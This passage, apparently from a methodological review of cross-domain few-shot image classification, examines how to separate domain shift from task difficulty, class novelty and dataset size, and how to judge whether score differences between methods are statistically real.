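These versions of Places and Plantae are smaller than the ones Tseng and colleagues used. Places has 16 kinds of scene instead of 365, and Plantae keeps the 69 plant classes with the most images.

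Accuracy after ImageNet pre-training does not closely follow a target's similarity to ImageNet; the target's difficulty is a better match. Accuracy is highest on CropDisease, one of the three targets furthest from ImageNet, and much lower on Plantae than on EuroSAT, even though Plantae is nearer to ImageNet.

A rank correlation puts this in one number. If d is the difference between a dataset's positions in two rankings of n datasets, then

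ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Across the eight targets, accuracy after ImageNet pre-training has a rank correlation of 0.83 with ease (the reverse of difficulty) and 0.38 with similarity.

Ranked from nearest to furthest by similarity to the source, the four BSCD-FSL targets are EuroSAT, CropDisease, ISIC and ChestX. From easiest to hardest, they are CropDisease, EuroSAT, ISIC and ChestX. Only the first two change places, so Σd² = 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Across all eight targets, Σd² is 58 and ρ is only 0.31. Guo and colleagues ordered the four BSCD-FSL targets by perspective, content and colour, and their order matches the order of difficulty exactly.

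Across BSCD-FSL's four targets, distance from the source and difficulty increase nearly together. Adding Places, CUB, Cars and Plantae helps separate the two effects, because CUB is close to the source but fairly hard, while CropDisease is far from it but easy.

The correlation of 0.8 between distance and difficulty is a property of the datasets that Guo and colleagues picked, and it does not show that distant datasets are generally hard. Four of the 24 possible orderings of four datasets have a correlation of at least 0.8 with any given ranking, so one benchmark in six would reach that figure by chance. The correlation falls to 0.4 with most of the other feature extractors, which put ISIC ahead of CropDisease.

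In BSCD-FSL, accuracy after ImageNet pre-training falls by 67 points from CropDisease to ChestX. Accuracy falls by 60 points for the network trained on the target's own labels, which faces no change of image type. By this comparison, the target's difficulty could account for about nine-tenths of the drop, without any domain shift.

But that count may attribute too much to difficulty, because scores near 20% have little room left to fall. An alternative is to subtract the 20% expected from guessing from both accuracies, then divide the ImageNet network's result by the reference network's. The ratio is 92% on CropDisease, 84% on EuroSAT, 68% on ISIC and 29% on ChestX, so by this measure the loss does grow steadily along the benchmark's order. Neither calculation gives a clean estimate of domain shift, because both use a reference network that has already seen the test classes. But both indicate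 that the raw accuracies greatly overstate its effect.

A different comparison gives better evidence that distance matters. Oh and colleagues repeated the test with a 50-layer network, which was also trained on ImageNet and models its photographs better. Among the four targets that resemble those photographs, accuracy rose by about 7 points on Places, CUB and Cars and by 3.6 on Plantae. Among the four distant targets, it rose by 1.2 points on EuroSAT, hardly changed on CropDisease and ChestX, and fell by 2.1 on ISIC. Difficulty alone cannot explain this pattern, since EuroSAT and CropDisease are the two easiest targets and accuracy on them could still have risen by 12 and 7 points.

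### Training on the target's own images without labels

Self-supervised learning allows a further split. It trains a network without labels, for example by teaching it that two altered copies of a picture (cropped, recoloured or blurred) belong together. A network trained this way on the target's images learns how they look but gets no information about their classes. Oh and colleagues trained networks this way on the same 20% of each target, with the labels removed. They used a method called SimCLR for most targets and one called BYOL for ChestX, where SimCLR did badly.

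The next table compares three ways to train the same ten-layer network on the BSCD-FSL targets, again with five classes and five examples.

| Target | miniImageNet, with labels | Target images, no labels | Target images, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CropDisease | 91.32% | 97.24% | 99.00% |
| EuroSAT | 84.00% | 92.36% | 95.37% |
| ISIC | 40.84% | 46.76% | 56.94% |
| ChestX | 27.01% | 27.71% | 36.59% |

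Unlabelled target images close about three-quarters of the gap between the first and last columns on CropDisease and EuroSAT, a little over a third on ISIC, and 7% on ChestX. On CropDisease and EuroSAT, the photograph-trained network fell short mostly because it had not been trained on images like these.

The larger network gave nearly the same result for X-rays. It scored 25.5% after ImageNet pre-training, 28.4% after self-supervised training on about 5,000 chest X-rays, and 39.2% when training also used their labels. Making the images less unfamiliar therefore added about 3 points, and using the labels added another 11. This fits the idea that ChestX scores are low mainly because the findings are hard to recognise, but it doesn't prove it. Self-supervised training also teaches a network to ignore blurring and cropping, which may make it miss the faint signs that distinguish one finding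 from another.

ChestX may be of little use for measuring domain shift. In *How Well Do Self-Supervised Methods Perform in Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning?*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) paired each of seven 50-layer networks trained on ImageNet, six without labels and one with them, with five kinds of classifier. All 35 combinations scored between 23.3% and 26.8% on ChestX, while on EuroSAT they ranged from 74.1% to 86.5%. Because the ChestX scores are all within 3.5 points of each other and only a few points above guessing, it is hard to tell from them whether one source is better than another.

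Accuracy on the source can't replace a measure of distance either. Zhang and colleagues trained a ten-layer network on miniImageNet in several ways. With a linear classifier, the self-supervised version scored 59.5% on new miniImageNet classes and the ordinary supervised version 74.2%. But the self-supervised version scored higher on all four BSCD-FSL targets.

### When unlabelled target images beat ImageNet

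Oh and colleagues used their two measures to predict which kind of pre-training works better. They recommend self-supervised training on the target's images when the target is distant from the source, and supervised training on ImageNet when the target is near but difficult. They measured the benefit of self-supervision as the proportion by which it reduces the ImageNet network's error.

Self-supervision cut the error on CropDisease by about 65% but more than tripled it on CUB, where accuracy fell from 83.9% to 47.4%. With the smaller network, SimCLR needed only 5% of the images in EuroSAT, CropDisease and ISIC to beat supervised training on ImageNet. For EuroSAT, that is about 1,400 satellite images, compared with ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. Strong alterations of the images mattered a good deal to these results. One self-supervised method gained 27.5 points on EuroSAT from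 the addition of blurring and random conversion to grey.

Similarity to the source alone would have predicted the benefit of self-supervision poorly. Places and CUB are the two nearest targets, yet self-supervision was slightly better than ImageNet on Places and 37 points worse on CUB. Difficulty appears to explain the difference, because the benefit of self-supervision shrinks from Places to Plantae, Cars and CUB, which is also their order from easy to hard.

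Their data cannot rule out dataset size as a simpler explanation. Self-supervised training used about 5,500 images from Places, 5,300 from Plantae, 3,200 from Cars and 2,400 from CUB, so among these four near targets, the smaller datasets are also the ones ranked as more difficult. Smaller datasets gave both the self-supervised network and the network behind the difficulty score less to learn from. The distant targets weaken this objection, since ISIC has far fewer images than ChestX and gained more from self-supervision, but four datasets are too few to settle much. Cutting all the datasets to the same number of images would test the explanation directly.

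Combining the two kinds of training usually worked best. One version first trained on ImageNet labels and then on a mixture of ImageNet labels and unlabelled target images, with seven-eighths of the weight on the target. With BYOL, it beat ImageNet pre-training alone on all eight targets, by 0.4 points on CUB and up to 11 on Plantae. This training needs thousands of extra images from the target, so it is impossible with only a support set of, say, 25 labelled X-rays. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those of methods that use only a support set.

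### Predicting the best source

A distance is most useful if someone can use it to choose a source before training on all of them. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues tested this on eight datasets: music notation, Egyptian hieroglyphs, three sets of handwritten characters, medical scans and two sets of natural photographs. They used each dataset as a source for every other, giving 56 ordered pairs. For each pair, they measured the gain in target accuracy from pre-training on the source, compared with no pre-training.

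They then calculated about 25 descriptors of each pair. Some compare simple properties, such as brightness, colourfulness, the number of images per class, or whether both datasets belong to the same broad category. Others compare the two feature distributions, for instance by how much of the target's distribution the source's covers. A few use a small model trained on the target's support set, such as its error in reconstructing source images.

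No single descriptor predicted the gain well:

| Descriptor | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Difference in images per class | 0.365 |
| Same broad category or not | 0.359 |
| Contrast between near and far classes | 0.355 |
| Distance to the nearest class | 0.321 |
| Best measure of feature overlap (DINOv2 features) | 0.314 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.169 |
| Best combined factor | 0.748 |

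A correlation of 0.365 accounts for about 13% of the variation in gains. The strongest descriptor, the number of images per class, reflects how someone assembled a dataset, not the distance between kinds of image. A good predictor of transfer may work partly because of properties like this one, so a descriptor can predict the gain without establishing that the gain depends on domain shift.

The combined factor comes from factor analysis, a technique that replaces many overlapping measurements with a few weighted sums of them. Of the seven factors it produced, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues kept the one that correlated best with the gains, at 0.748, which accounts for about 56% of their variation. The overlap of features in a model trained on the target's support set contributed most to this factor. The next two factors had correlations of 0.439 and 0.383.

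They used this factor to rank the seven candidate sources for each target. The median accuracy loss from using the top-ranked source instead of the best one was 1.37 points. The top-ranked source beat the average source by 6.8 to 8.7 points, depending on the kind of pre-training. When the models also adapted to the support set, this gain fell to 3.0–3.5 points, so adaptation partly made up for a poor choice of source.

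A much simpler rule, choosing a source from the same broad category as the target where there was one, came close, with a median loss of 2.41 points. Choosing by a single measure of how well the source covers the target's features gave the same median loss. The elaborate combination's median loss was about a point lower.

### Can the combined factor be trusted?

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues picked the best of seven factors by its correlation with the gains, then reported that correlation and the losses on the same pairs. Picking the best of several factors this way makes the chosen one look better than it is. If all seven factors were unrelated to the gains and the 56 pairs were independent, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.22, far below the reported 0.75.

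But the pairs are not independent. Each dataset is the target in seven pairs and the source in seven, so one that is easy to transfer to raises seven gains at once. In the worst case, the 56 pairs hold only as much information as eight independent observations, and the best of seven unrelated factors would then typically correlate at about 0.63. The effective number of observations must lie somewhere between 8 and 56. A correlation of 0.75 is above the typical chance value at both extremes, so some real relationship is likely, but the margin could be small.

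They also looked at the results when choosing among several rotations, which are different ways to divide the same descriptors among factors. One rotation was aligned to a target during calibration. If that alignment used the gains, it comes close to fitting a regression of the gains on seven variables, which fits any eight independent observations perfectly. The 1.37 points are therefore best read as the loss on known datasets, and the loss on a new one is probably larger.

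The simple category rule deserves more confidence because it has no fitted weights. Selection still makes it look slightly better than it is, since it was one of the two best of about 25 descriptors.

A fair test would leave out one dataset completely, both as source and as target. The remaining seven form 42 pairs, which are enough to choose a rotation and a factor. The chosen factor would then rank the seven sources for the dataset left out. Repeating this for each dataset would give only eight losses to average, but each would come from a target that played no part in choosing the factor.

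The factor should also be compared with a stronger baseline than the average source. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) shows why for a closely related problem, choosing among pre-trained networks for a given target. It examined scores that predict how well each of eleven networks will do after fine-tuning. It measured their agreement with the true ranking by a weighted Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none, and counts mistakes near the top more heavily. The best of these scores, LogME, averaged 0.57 over six datasets. A fixed ranking that ignored the target and mostly put larger networks first averaged 0.91.

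Larger networks were better almost everywhere, so the scores had little to predict. When Singh and colleagues removed the larger versions of the same designs, every score fell below 0.6 on four of the six datasets. Their fixed list probably also benefited from hindsight, since they wrote it after seeing which networks tended to perform best. The equivalent baseline for source selection is a list that ranks the sources in the same order for every target. If one or two sources help most targets, such a list could perform nearly as well as the factor without measuring distance.

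Results of this kind also change easily with the set-up. Agostinelli and colleagues ran 715,000 variations of such comparisons. As summarised in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026), small changes in the networks, the target or the way of scoring agreement altered which predictor came first, and the choice of target was among the factors that mattered most. According to *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025), most predictors assume that every candidate network was trained on a large collection like ImageNet, and can become unreliable when one was not.

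A predictor called the H-score has to estimate how features vary together, so it becomes unstable on few-shot tasks, which have fewer images than features. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 images, while the 101-layer network used for the domain similarity produces 2,048 features per image.

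## Changing one factor at a time

Scores for distance and difficulty describe datasets as they are. An experiment can go further by changing one property of the training data, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how much accuracy changes.

### The two-by-two design

The cleanest experiment fixes the test tasks and varies only the source. Suppose the test tasks show clip-art drawings of 15 household objects. Four copies of one network then train on four different sources:

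- other clip art of the same 15 objects
- clip art of 15 different objects
- photographs of the same 15 objects
- photographs of 15 different objects

The sources have the same number of classes and the same number of images, and training lasts equally long on each. All four models are tested on the same tasks, so differences between their scores can't come from some models getting harder tasks. The accuracies in this table are made up to show the arithmetic.

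| Source | Same classes as the test | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain as the test | 90% | 78% |
| Different domain | 70% | 50% |

A normal cross-domain test yields only the 50%, which is 40 points below the 90% in the opposite corner. How those 40 points divide between domain and classes depends on which is changed first. Changing the domain first lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%, and changing the classes then lowers it to 50%, so each change accounts for 20 points. Changing the classes first lowers accuracy by only 12 points, from 90% to 78%, and changing the domain then lowers it by 28.

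Neither order is more correct than the other. Domain shift costs 20 points for a model that already knows the classes and 28 for a model that doesn't, and the difference between those costs is the interaction:

(78 − 50) − (90 − 70) = 8 points

With no interaction, the last cell would be 58%. Averaging over the two orders of changing the factors gives 24 points for the domain and 16 for the classes, but this splits the interaction equally between them and hides it. When the factors interact, the effect of domain shift has no single value, so a paper that has all four scores should report them all.

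The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The change of domain has nearly the same effect on the odds of a correct answer in both cases, dividing them by about 3.9 when the classes are familiar and by about 3.5 when they are new. The 8-point interaction in this example therefore comes mostly from measuring in percentage points, which leave little room near the top of the scale.

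Researchers already run tests that belong in each cell. Ordinary few-shot learning goes at the top right and cross-domain few-shot learning at the bottom right. A model trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on ImageNet-Sketch goes at the bottom left, and the reference network used to compute the few-shot difficulty score goes at the top left. But these scores come from different test tasks, so the differences between them don't isolate the effect of one factor. The studies below each compare two or three conditions, and none fills all four cells with the same test tasks.

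### In-domain against out-of-domain pre-training

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues compared the two cells with new classes. They trained Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and Relation Networks on each of their eight datasets, then tested every model on held-out classes from each dataset, using 5-way and 20-way tasks with 1, 5 or 10 examples per class. The baseline networks had no pre-training and learned only from the support set. The out-of-domain result for each target dataset is the average over models trained on the other seven datasets.

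In-domain pre-training raised accuracy by 33.41 points over the baseline, compared with 23.75 points for out-of-domain pre-training. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call the 9.66-point gap an optimistic bias in the usual few-shot benchmarks, which let a model train on hundreds of images per class from the target's own dataset. The gap was much smaller on the two natural-photograph datasets, miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS (a few-shot version of CIFAR-100).

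| Target | In-domain gain | Out-of-domain gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all targets | 33.41 | 23.75 | 9.66 |
| CIFAR-FS | 13.43 | 10.45 | 2.98 |
| miniImageNet | 9.97 | 7.95 | 2.02 |

Pre-training of any kind helped less on photographs, so there was less to lose from domain shift. The loss was 20% of the in-domain gain on miniImageNet and 22% on CIFAR-FS, compared with 29% on average, which is a much milder contrast than in percentage points. The loss of only 2 points on miniImageNet is still surprising, since six of its seven outside sources contain handwriting, music notation, hieroglyphs or medical scans.

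Fine-tuning on the support set can make up for part of the accuracy gap between in-domain and out-of-domain pre-training. When Galan-Cuenca and colleagues fine-tuned each pre-trained model on the support set of the test task, accuracy rose by an average of 7.69 points after out-of-domain pre-training and 1.37 after in-domain pre-training, which shrank the gap from 9.66 points to 3.34. The benefit after out-of-domain pre-training grew from 3.80 points with one example per class to 10.15 with ten. After in-domain pre-training, fine-tuning on one example per class lowered accuracy by 0.45 points.

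The design holds the test tasks, the architectures and the number of training tasks fixed, and the classes are new in every condition, but the size of the source changes along with its domain. TKH, a collection of characters from historical documents, has 323,498 images in 347 classes, while the set of hieroglyphs has 4,210 images in 18 classes. When TKH is the target, its in-domain source is larger than any outside source. When the hieroglyphs are the target, the in-domain source has about 14 classes and is compared with sources that have hundreds. Luo and colleagues found that error falls steadily as source classes increase, so part of each gap between in-domain and outside sources reflects the number of classes, which could favor either source depending on the target.

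The stated rule gives 80% of the classes to training, which would leave only two of the medical scans' 11 classes for testing. A 5-way task needs five, so the split for the scans must have been different.

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also shrank every image to 40 by 40 pixels so that one network could handle all the datasets. Photographs lose more detail from this than single characters do, so the gap on natural images might be larger at normal resolution. The in-domain models look undertrained. They reached 62.3% on Omniglot in 5-way 1-shot tasks, while Prototypical Networks trained on other Omniglot characters classify almost every image correctly in Luo and colleagues' 5-way 5-shot tests. Better-trained in-domain models would probably have widened the gap.

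Omniglot also shows that an outside source can outperform the in-domain one. In 20-way 5-shot tasks, the in-domain source scored 61.7%, while outside sources scored between 45.5% and 72.6%, with an average of 53.8%. The gap is therefore positive against the average outside source but negative against the best one. A practitioner who chooses a source carefully would lose less accuracy than the average suggests.

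The reported average out-of-domain gain, 23.75 points, is higher than the gain in both 5-way tasks (23.64) and 20-way tasks (10), so it can't be a weighted average of the two. An appendix gives 20.35 for what appears to be the same average, which would make the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain gains 13 points instead of 9.66. In-domain pre-training clearly helped more on average in this experiment, but the gap isn't known precisely enough to justify the decimal places in 9.66.

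The gap also combines two advantages, familiarity with the kind of image and practice with related classes. One result from Galan-Cuenca and colleagues helps to separate these for the outside sources. They pre-trained without labels by treating every image as its own class, with altered copies as its support images. Without adaptation, this gave a gain of 19.78 points, compared with 20.35 with the real labels, so the outside classes themselves evidently taught the models very little that was useful for the target. The same label-free training on in-domain images would show how much of the in-domain advantage comes from familiarity with the kind of image, as it did for Oh and colleagues on the BSCD-FSL targets.

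### Graded shifts within one kind of imaging

Instead of comparing near with far, a benchmark can line up several targets at increasing distances from one source. Shakeri, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *FHIST*, did this with histology, the study of tissue under a microscope. Their source was a set of 280,000 images of colorectal tissue, and they chose three targets:

- NCT, which shows colorectal tissue from other institutions (near)
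- LC25000, which shows lung and colon tissue (middle)
- BreakHis, which shows breast tissue (far)

All the images are microscope pictures of tissue, so there is no jump in imaging method like the one from photographs to X-rays that dominates BSCD-FSL. The source data, the network, the number of classes per task and the number of examples per class also stay fixed. With five examples per class, a new classifier trained on frozen features scored 81.4% on the near target, 79.2% on the middle one and 56.9% on the far one.

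Changing the organ also changes many other things. NCT shares tissue types such as debris and muscle with the source, so not all of its classes are new. LC25000 has five classes, so every 5-way task contains the same five. Those classes come from two organs, and Shakeri and colleagues point out that tissues from different organs are fairly easy to tell apart. BreakHis has eight types of breast tumour, photographed at four magnifications, and its classes overlap heavily in feature space.

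A network with random weights can be used to check how much of the grading is due to difficulty. Shakeri and colleagues include one in a comparison of network designs, where they used a small vision transformer and a transductive classifier. The figures are for five examples per class.

| Target | Random weights | Trained on colorectal tissue | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCT (near) | 63.3% | 79.4% | 16.1 |
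| LC25000 (middle) | 69.4% | 81.9% | 12.5 |
| BreakHis (far) | 41.2% | 55.3% | 14.1 |

The untrained network scores 28 points lower on BreakHis than on LC25000, and the trained one scores 27 points lower, so nearly all of the drop must come from the tasks themselves. Training on the source also helped about as much on breast tissue as on the nearer targets. With one example per class, the results are closer to what domain shift would produce, since the gain from training falls from 16.4 points on the near target to 8.0 on the middle one and 3.8 on the far one. With ten examples, however, the gain is largest on BreakHis, at 20.2 points. The labels "near", "middle" and "far" describe the organs accurately but are a poor guide to how much accuracy drops when the organ changes.

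*Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift* (Chu, Tarroni and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by varying the source instead of the target. Chu, Tarroni and Li trained an object detector on one of two sets of pill photographs, then adapted it to five new kinds of pill. They used the same support images and the same 516 cluttered test scenes for both sources. One source shows a single pill per image under controlled conditions. The other shows several pills at once, often overlapping or in pill organisers, as the test scenes do. The sources are similar in size, at 8,973 and 8,262 images.

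The detector trained on realistic scenes handled clutter and overlap better, especially when it had few labelled examples. It did so even though the realistic source has only 32 classes, against 196 in the single-pill source, and more classes usually help. The annotations are a more serious confound, because the box around each pill in the single-pill source is the whole image, which gives a detector no practice at finding pills. Some of the difference may therefore come from the labels rather than from how the pictures look.

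### New classes from the same dataset

In the top row of the two-by-two table, the domain stays the same and the classes change. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, measured both cells of this row on ordinary few-shot benchmarks. For miniImageNet, they drew test tasks from about 700 unused ImageNet images of each training class, and also ran the usual tasks with new classes. For three other benchmarks, they held back a fifth of the images of each training class for testing. The same trained model gets one score for familiar classes and one for new ones.

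A related experiment used Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs. In each task, the model must recognise shoes that have a certain pair of attributes, given five examples with the pair and five without. Prototypical Networks scored 86.6% when the test attributes came from the same pool as the training attributes and 74.7% when they were different. Three other meta-learning methods also lost about 12 points. The photographs all come from one shop's catalogue, so changing what the model must tell apart, without changing the camera or style, can lower accuracy by as much as many published domain gaps.

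New classes also changed which method scored best. MetaOpt with a support-vector classifier beat Prototypical Networks by 1.5 points on miniImageNet's new classes, but Prototypical Networks were ahead on familiar classes. Two plain classifiers beat every meta-learner on the new classes but did not beat the best meta-learner on the familiar ones. New classes therefore lower accuracy by different amounts for different methods, as a new domain does.

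This design does not control for the difficulty of the test classes. The familiar and new tasks contain different classes, and one group may be harder to tell apart. A crossover would remove this problem by training one model on classes A and another on classes B, and testing both on tasks from each group. Each group is then familiar to one model and new to the other, so any difference in difficulty affects the familiar and new averages equally.

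Arnold and Sha (2021), in *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning*, made the distance between training and test classes something the experimenter can set. They train a network on the whole dataset and reduce each class to its average point, as in the domain similarity calculation. Then they place two centres among these points, one for training and one for testing, and give every class a probability under each centre that depends on its distance from it. An optimiser moves the centres to minimise

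J = −Σᵢ log ½(p_train(yᵢ) + p_test(yᵢ)) + λ(D − R)²

where yᵢ is a class, D measures how far apart the two distributions are, R is the distance the experimenter wants and λ sets how strictly to enforce it. The sum rewards centres that fit the classes well. The last term penalises any departure from R. The 60% of classes that fit the training centre best become training classes, and the rest alternate between validation and test, so that those two sets are equally hard.

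This table gives the accuracy of Prototypical Networks in 5-way 5-shot tasks.

| Dataset | Random split | Small distance (0.04) | Large distance (0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 63.7% | 50.5% |
| miniImageNet | 69.7% | 66.6% | 60.4% |
| tieredImageNet | 85.5% | 84.3% | 78.6% |

Accuracy falls by 7 to 21 points across each row, even though the number of classes, the image source, the way and the shot stay the same. On CIFAR-100, the large-distance split is about as hard as FC100, an existing split that keeps whole families of classes together and on which accuracy is 51.2%.

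Increasing the distance between training and test classes also changes two other factors. The method looks for test classes that are far from the training classes but close to each other, which makes them harder for any model to separate. Arnold and Sha intend this because they want hard benchmarks, but it means that the falling scores combine poor transfer with harder tasks. The distance also depends on more than the classes themselves. In the feature space they inspected, traffic lights and theatres lay close together because both pictures contain a lot of red, while orangutans and macaques lay far apart. Splitting the classes by this distance therefore changes colours and textures too, which is a small domain shift inside one dataset.

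Fine-tuning suggests how much of the loss is recoverable. On the large-distance split of CIFAR-100, an ordinary classifier with fixed features scored 53.0%, and five steps of fine-tuning on the support set raised this to 71.0%. The gain was 8.6 points on miniImageNet and 1.7 on tieredImageNet. Fine-tuning on 25 images could hardly have helped so much on CIFAR-100 if the test classes had been inherently hard to separate, so a good part of the loss there came from features that didn't suit the new classes. The 71.0% score looks out of line, though, because MAML, which also adapts every layer, reached only 55.7% on the same split.

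### Shifting the support set against the query set

All the designs so far place the shift between training and testing. A shift can also occur within a task, when a user collects labelled examples under one set of conditions and classifies new images under another, for instance after a camera lens gets dirty. *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation* introduced three datasets for this case. Two apply artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and contrast changes to CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet. Each corruption counts as a domain, and a task's support images have a different corruption from its query images. The third dataset uses handwritten characters and treats each writer as a domain.

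Artificial corruption gives unusually tight control because it changes only how the pictures look, while their content and classes stay the same. Neither the test classes nor the test corruptions appear in training.

The proposed method, Transported Prototypes, is transductive. It finds how to move the support features onto the query features with the least total movement, which is the same calculation as the earth mover's distance. It then replaces each support feature with a weighted average of the query features it moves to, and computes prototypes as usual.

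| Dataset | Shots | Prototypical Networks, shifted | Transported Prototypes, shifted | Transported Prototypes, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 1 | 30.0% | 34.0% | 85.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 5 | 42.8% | 49.7% | 88.5% |
| Corrupted miniImageNet | 1 | 36.4% | 40.5% | 64.3% |
| Corrupted miniImageNet | 5 | 47.6% | 59.9% | 75.2% |
| Handwriting | 1 | 84.3% | 93.6% | 99.7% |

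The last two columns come from the same trained model and differ only in whether the support and query images share a domain. Both include the effects of new classes and new corruptions, so the difference between them measures only the effect of the mismatch between support and query images. On miniImageNet, the difference is 15 points with five examples and 24 with one.

The CIFAR-100 drop of 52 points is much less believable. Arnold and Sha report 55.0% for Prototypical Networks on clean CIFAR-100 images in 5-way 1-shot tasks, and 36.3% when whole families of classes go to the test set, as they do in the corrupted version. Both studies used small four-layer networks. A score of 85.7% on corrupted images is far higher than those figures suggest, even for a method that uses the unlabelled queries. Each test picture has 22 corrupted versions, and a test that put versions of one picture in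 both the support and the query set would produce scores like this. Nothing in the paper confirms that this happened, but until somebody explains the score, the miniImageNet result is safer to quote.

Chao, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning as Supervised Learning*, separated the shift within a task from the shift between training and test tasks. They used the clip art and product photographs from Office-Home, a dataset of 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles. They trained on 25 classes and tested on 25 others, with five classes and five examples per task.

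| Training tasks: support, query | Test tasks: support, query | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art, clip art | Clip art, clip art | 47.7% |
| Products, clip art | Products, clip art | 35.0% |
| Clip art, clip art | Products, clip art | 34.2% |
| Products, products | Products, clip art | 28.3% |

The query images are clip art in every test. Switching the support images to product photographs lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, even for a model trained on exactly that kind of task. The lower three rows share the same test tasks, so they show the effect of training on the wrong ones. Compared with the model trained on the matching tasks, a model trained only on clip art scored 0.8 points lower, and a model that had never seen clip art scored 6.7 points lower. Most of the loss therefore came from the mismatch between support and query images, which no choice among these training sources could remove.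 The 6.7 points may partly reflect the amount of data, since the model trained on both styles had more images to learn from.

### One set of classes in several styles

Office-Home has the same 65 classes in art, clip art, product photographs and everyday photographs, so a researcher can change the style of the training images without changing the training classes. This is impossible with a pair of datasets such as miniImageNet and CUB.

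*Combat Data Shift in Few-shot Learning with Knowledge Graph* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) splits the classes into 38 for training, 12 for validation and 15 for testing, and always tests in one target style. It compares three training sets. The table shows Prototypical Networks' average accuracy over 5-way and 10-way tasks with one and five examples.

| Training images | Target: products | Target: clip art |
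|---|---|---|
| 12 classes in the target style | 45.1% | 39.0% |
| The same, plus 38 classes in the three other styles | 56.4% | 46.5% |
| 38 classes in the target style | 58.0% | 49.1% |

Going from 12 to 38 classes in the target style added 12.9 points for products and 10.1 for clip art. When the extra classes came only in other styles, the gains were 11.3 and 7.5 points, or 88% and 74% as large. The loss from using other styles, 1.6 and 2.6 points, is small compared with the gain from more classes.

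The last two rows use the same classes and test tasks but different numbers of images, since three extra styles supply far more than one. The mixed training set also still contains 12 classes in the target style, so it is only partly out-of-domain. And all the networks had already trained on ImageNet, whose photographs helped every model with everyday objects. All three factors make the style look less important than it would in a strict test. The method matters too, as Matching Networks lost 5.7 points on products and 6.5 on clip art from the same change.

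Office-Home could fill all four cells of the two-by-two table, since every class exists in every style. It has about 60 images of each class in each style. A builder could hold back 20 clip-art images of each of the 15 test classes for the test tasks. Each of the four sources would then have 600 training images, 40 for each of 15 classes.

That is too few images to train a network of any size from scratch. Starting from ImageNet weights solves this, but all four models would then have seen many photographs, probably including some of the test objects, so the two "different domain" cells would no longer differ from the others in the way the table requires. Chao and colleagues instead trained a small four-layer network from scratch on this dataset and never got above 47.7%, which leaves little room to see differences. DomainNet, a larger collection with 345 classes in six styles, has enough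 images to train all four models without pretrained weights. The experiment also needs repeating with each style as the target, because Zhu and colleagues found a larger drop in performance for clip art than for products with the same classes and the same network.

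## Deciding whether a difference in scores is real

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with Office-Home, taking most of the training classes from other styles lowered accuracy on product photographs by 1.6 points. A gap that small might come from the change in style, or the randomly drawn test tasks might have happened to suit one model. The tuning of each method and the choice of datasets can also produce gaps as large as many that researchers attribute to domain shift.

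### The interval on an average

The usual average over 600 tasks comes with a 95% confidence interval, for example 62.0% ± 0.8. The calculation needs the number of tasks T and the standard deviation σ of the accuracies, which measures how far individual tasks typically lie from the mean. The interval extends either side of the mean by

1.96 · σ / √T

If the standard deviation of scores across tasks, σ, is 10 points, 600 tasks give a 95% confidence interval of ±1.96 × 10 / √600, or about ±0.8 points. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. With the same σ, the 2,000 tasks per dataset that Luo and colleagues used would give ±0.44 points.

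Boudiaf, Masud and colleagues (2020), in *Transductive Information Maximization For Few-Shot Learning*, averaged scores over 10,000 tasks, which would give an interval of ±0.2 percentage points. Two versions of their method, trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds, scored 71.0% and 70.3%. They reported no intervals for this test, but 10,000 tasks are enough to separate scores that close.

Tests of large pre-trained models have often used far fewer tasks. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, which introduced FewTrans, criticises earlier work for reporting results on one task, or a few (usually three), without error bars. When a small DINOv2 model was tested on single EuroSAT tasks with one example per class, the 95% range of scores ran from under 50% to over 80%, depending on which images were chosen for the support set.

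A range that wide implies a standard deviation of about 8 points. The average of three such tasks is uncertain by about 9 points either way, while the average of 600 is uncertain by only 0.6. On three tasks, a model that is really five points better could easily score lower.

### Comparing two methods on the same tasks

A task with two similar classes or an untypical support image tends to be hard for every method. If two methods run on the same tasks, subtracting their scores task by task removes much of this shared difficulty. The interval then depends on the spread of the differences:

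Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance between two methods' scores is large when both do poorly on the same tasks, and the per-task differences then vary less. If those differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference over 600 tasks is ±1.96 × 4 / √600 = ±0.32 points. A lead of 0.5 points is then statistically significant, even though the methods' separate intervals of ±0.8 points mostly overlap.

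The benefit depends on how strongly the two methods' scores correlate. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, plotted the scores of two methods on the same Traffic Signs tasks and found a correlation of 0.675. The table assumes 600 tasks and a spread of 10 points for each method.

| Comparison | Spread of the difference | Interval on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each method | 14.1 | ±1.13 |
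| Same tasks, correlation 0.675 | 8.1 | ±0.65 |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.92 | 4.0 | ±0.32 |

Many readers check whether the two published intervals overlap. With ±0.8 on each, the scores must differ by more than 1.6 points to pass this check, which is stricter than necessary even when the two methods were tested on different tasks.

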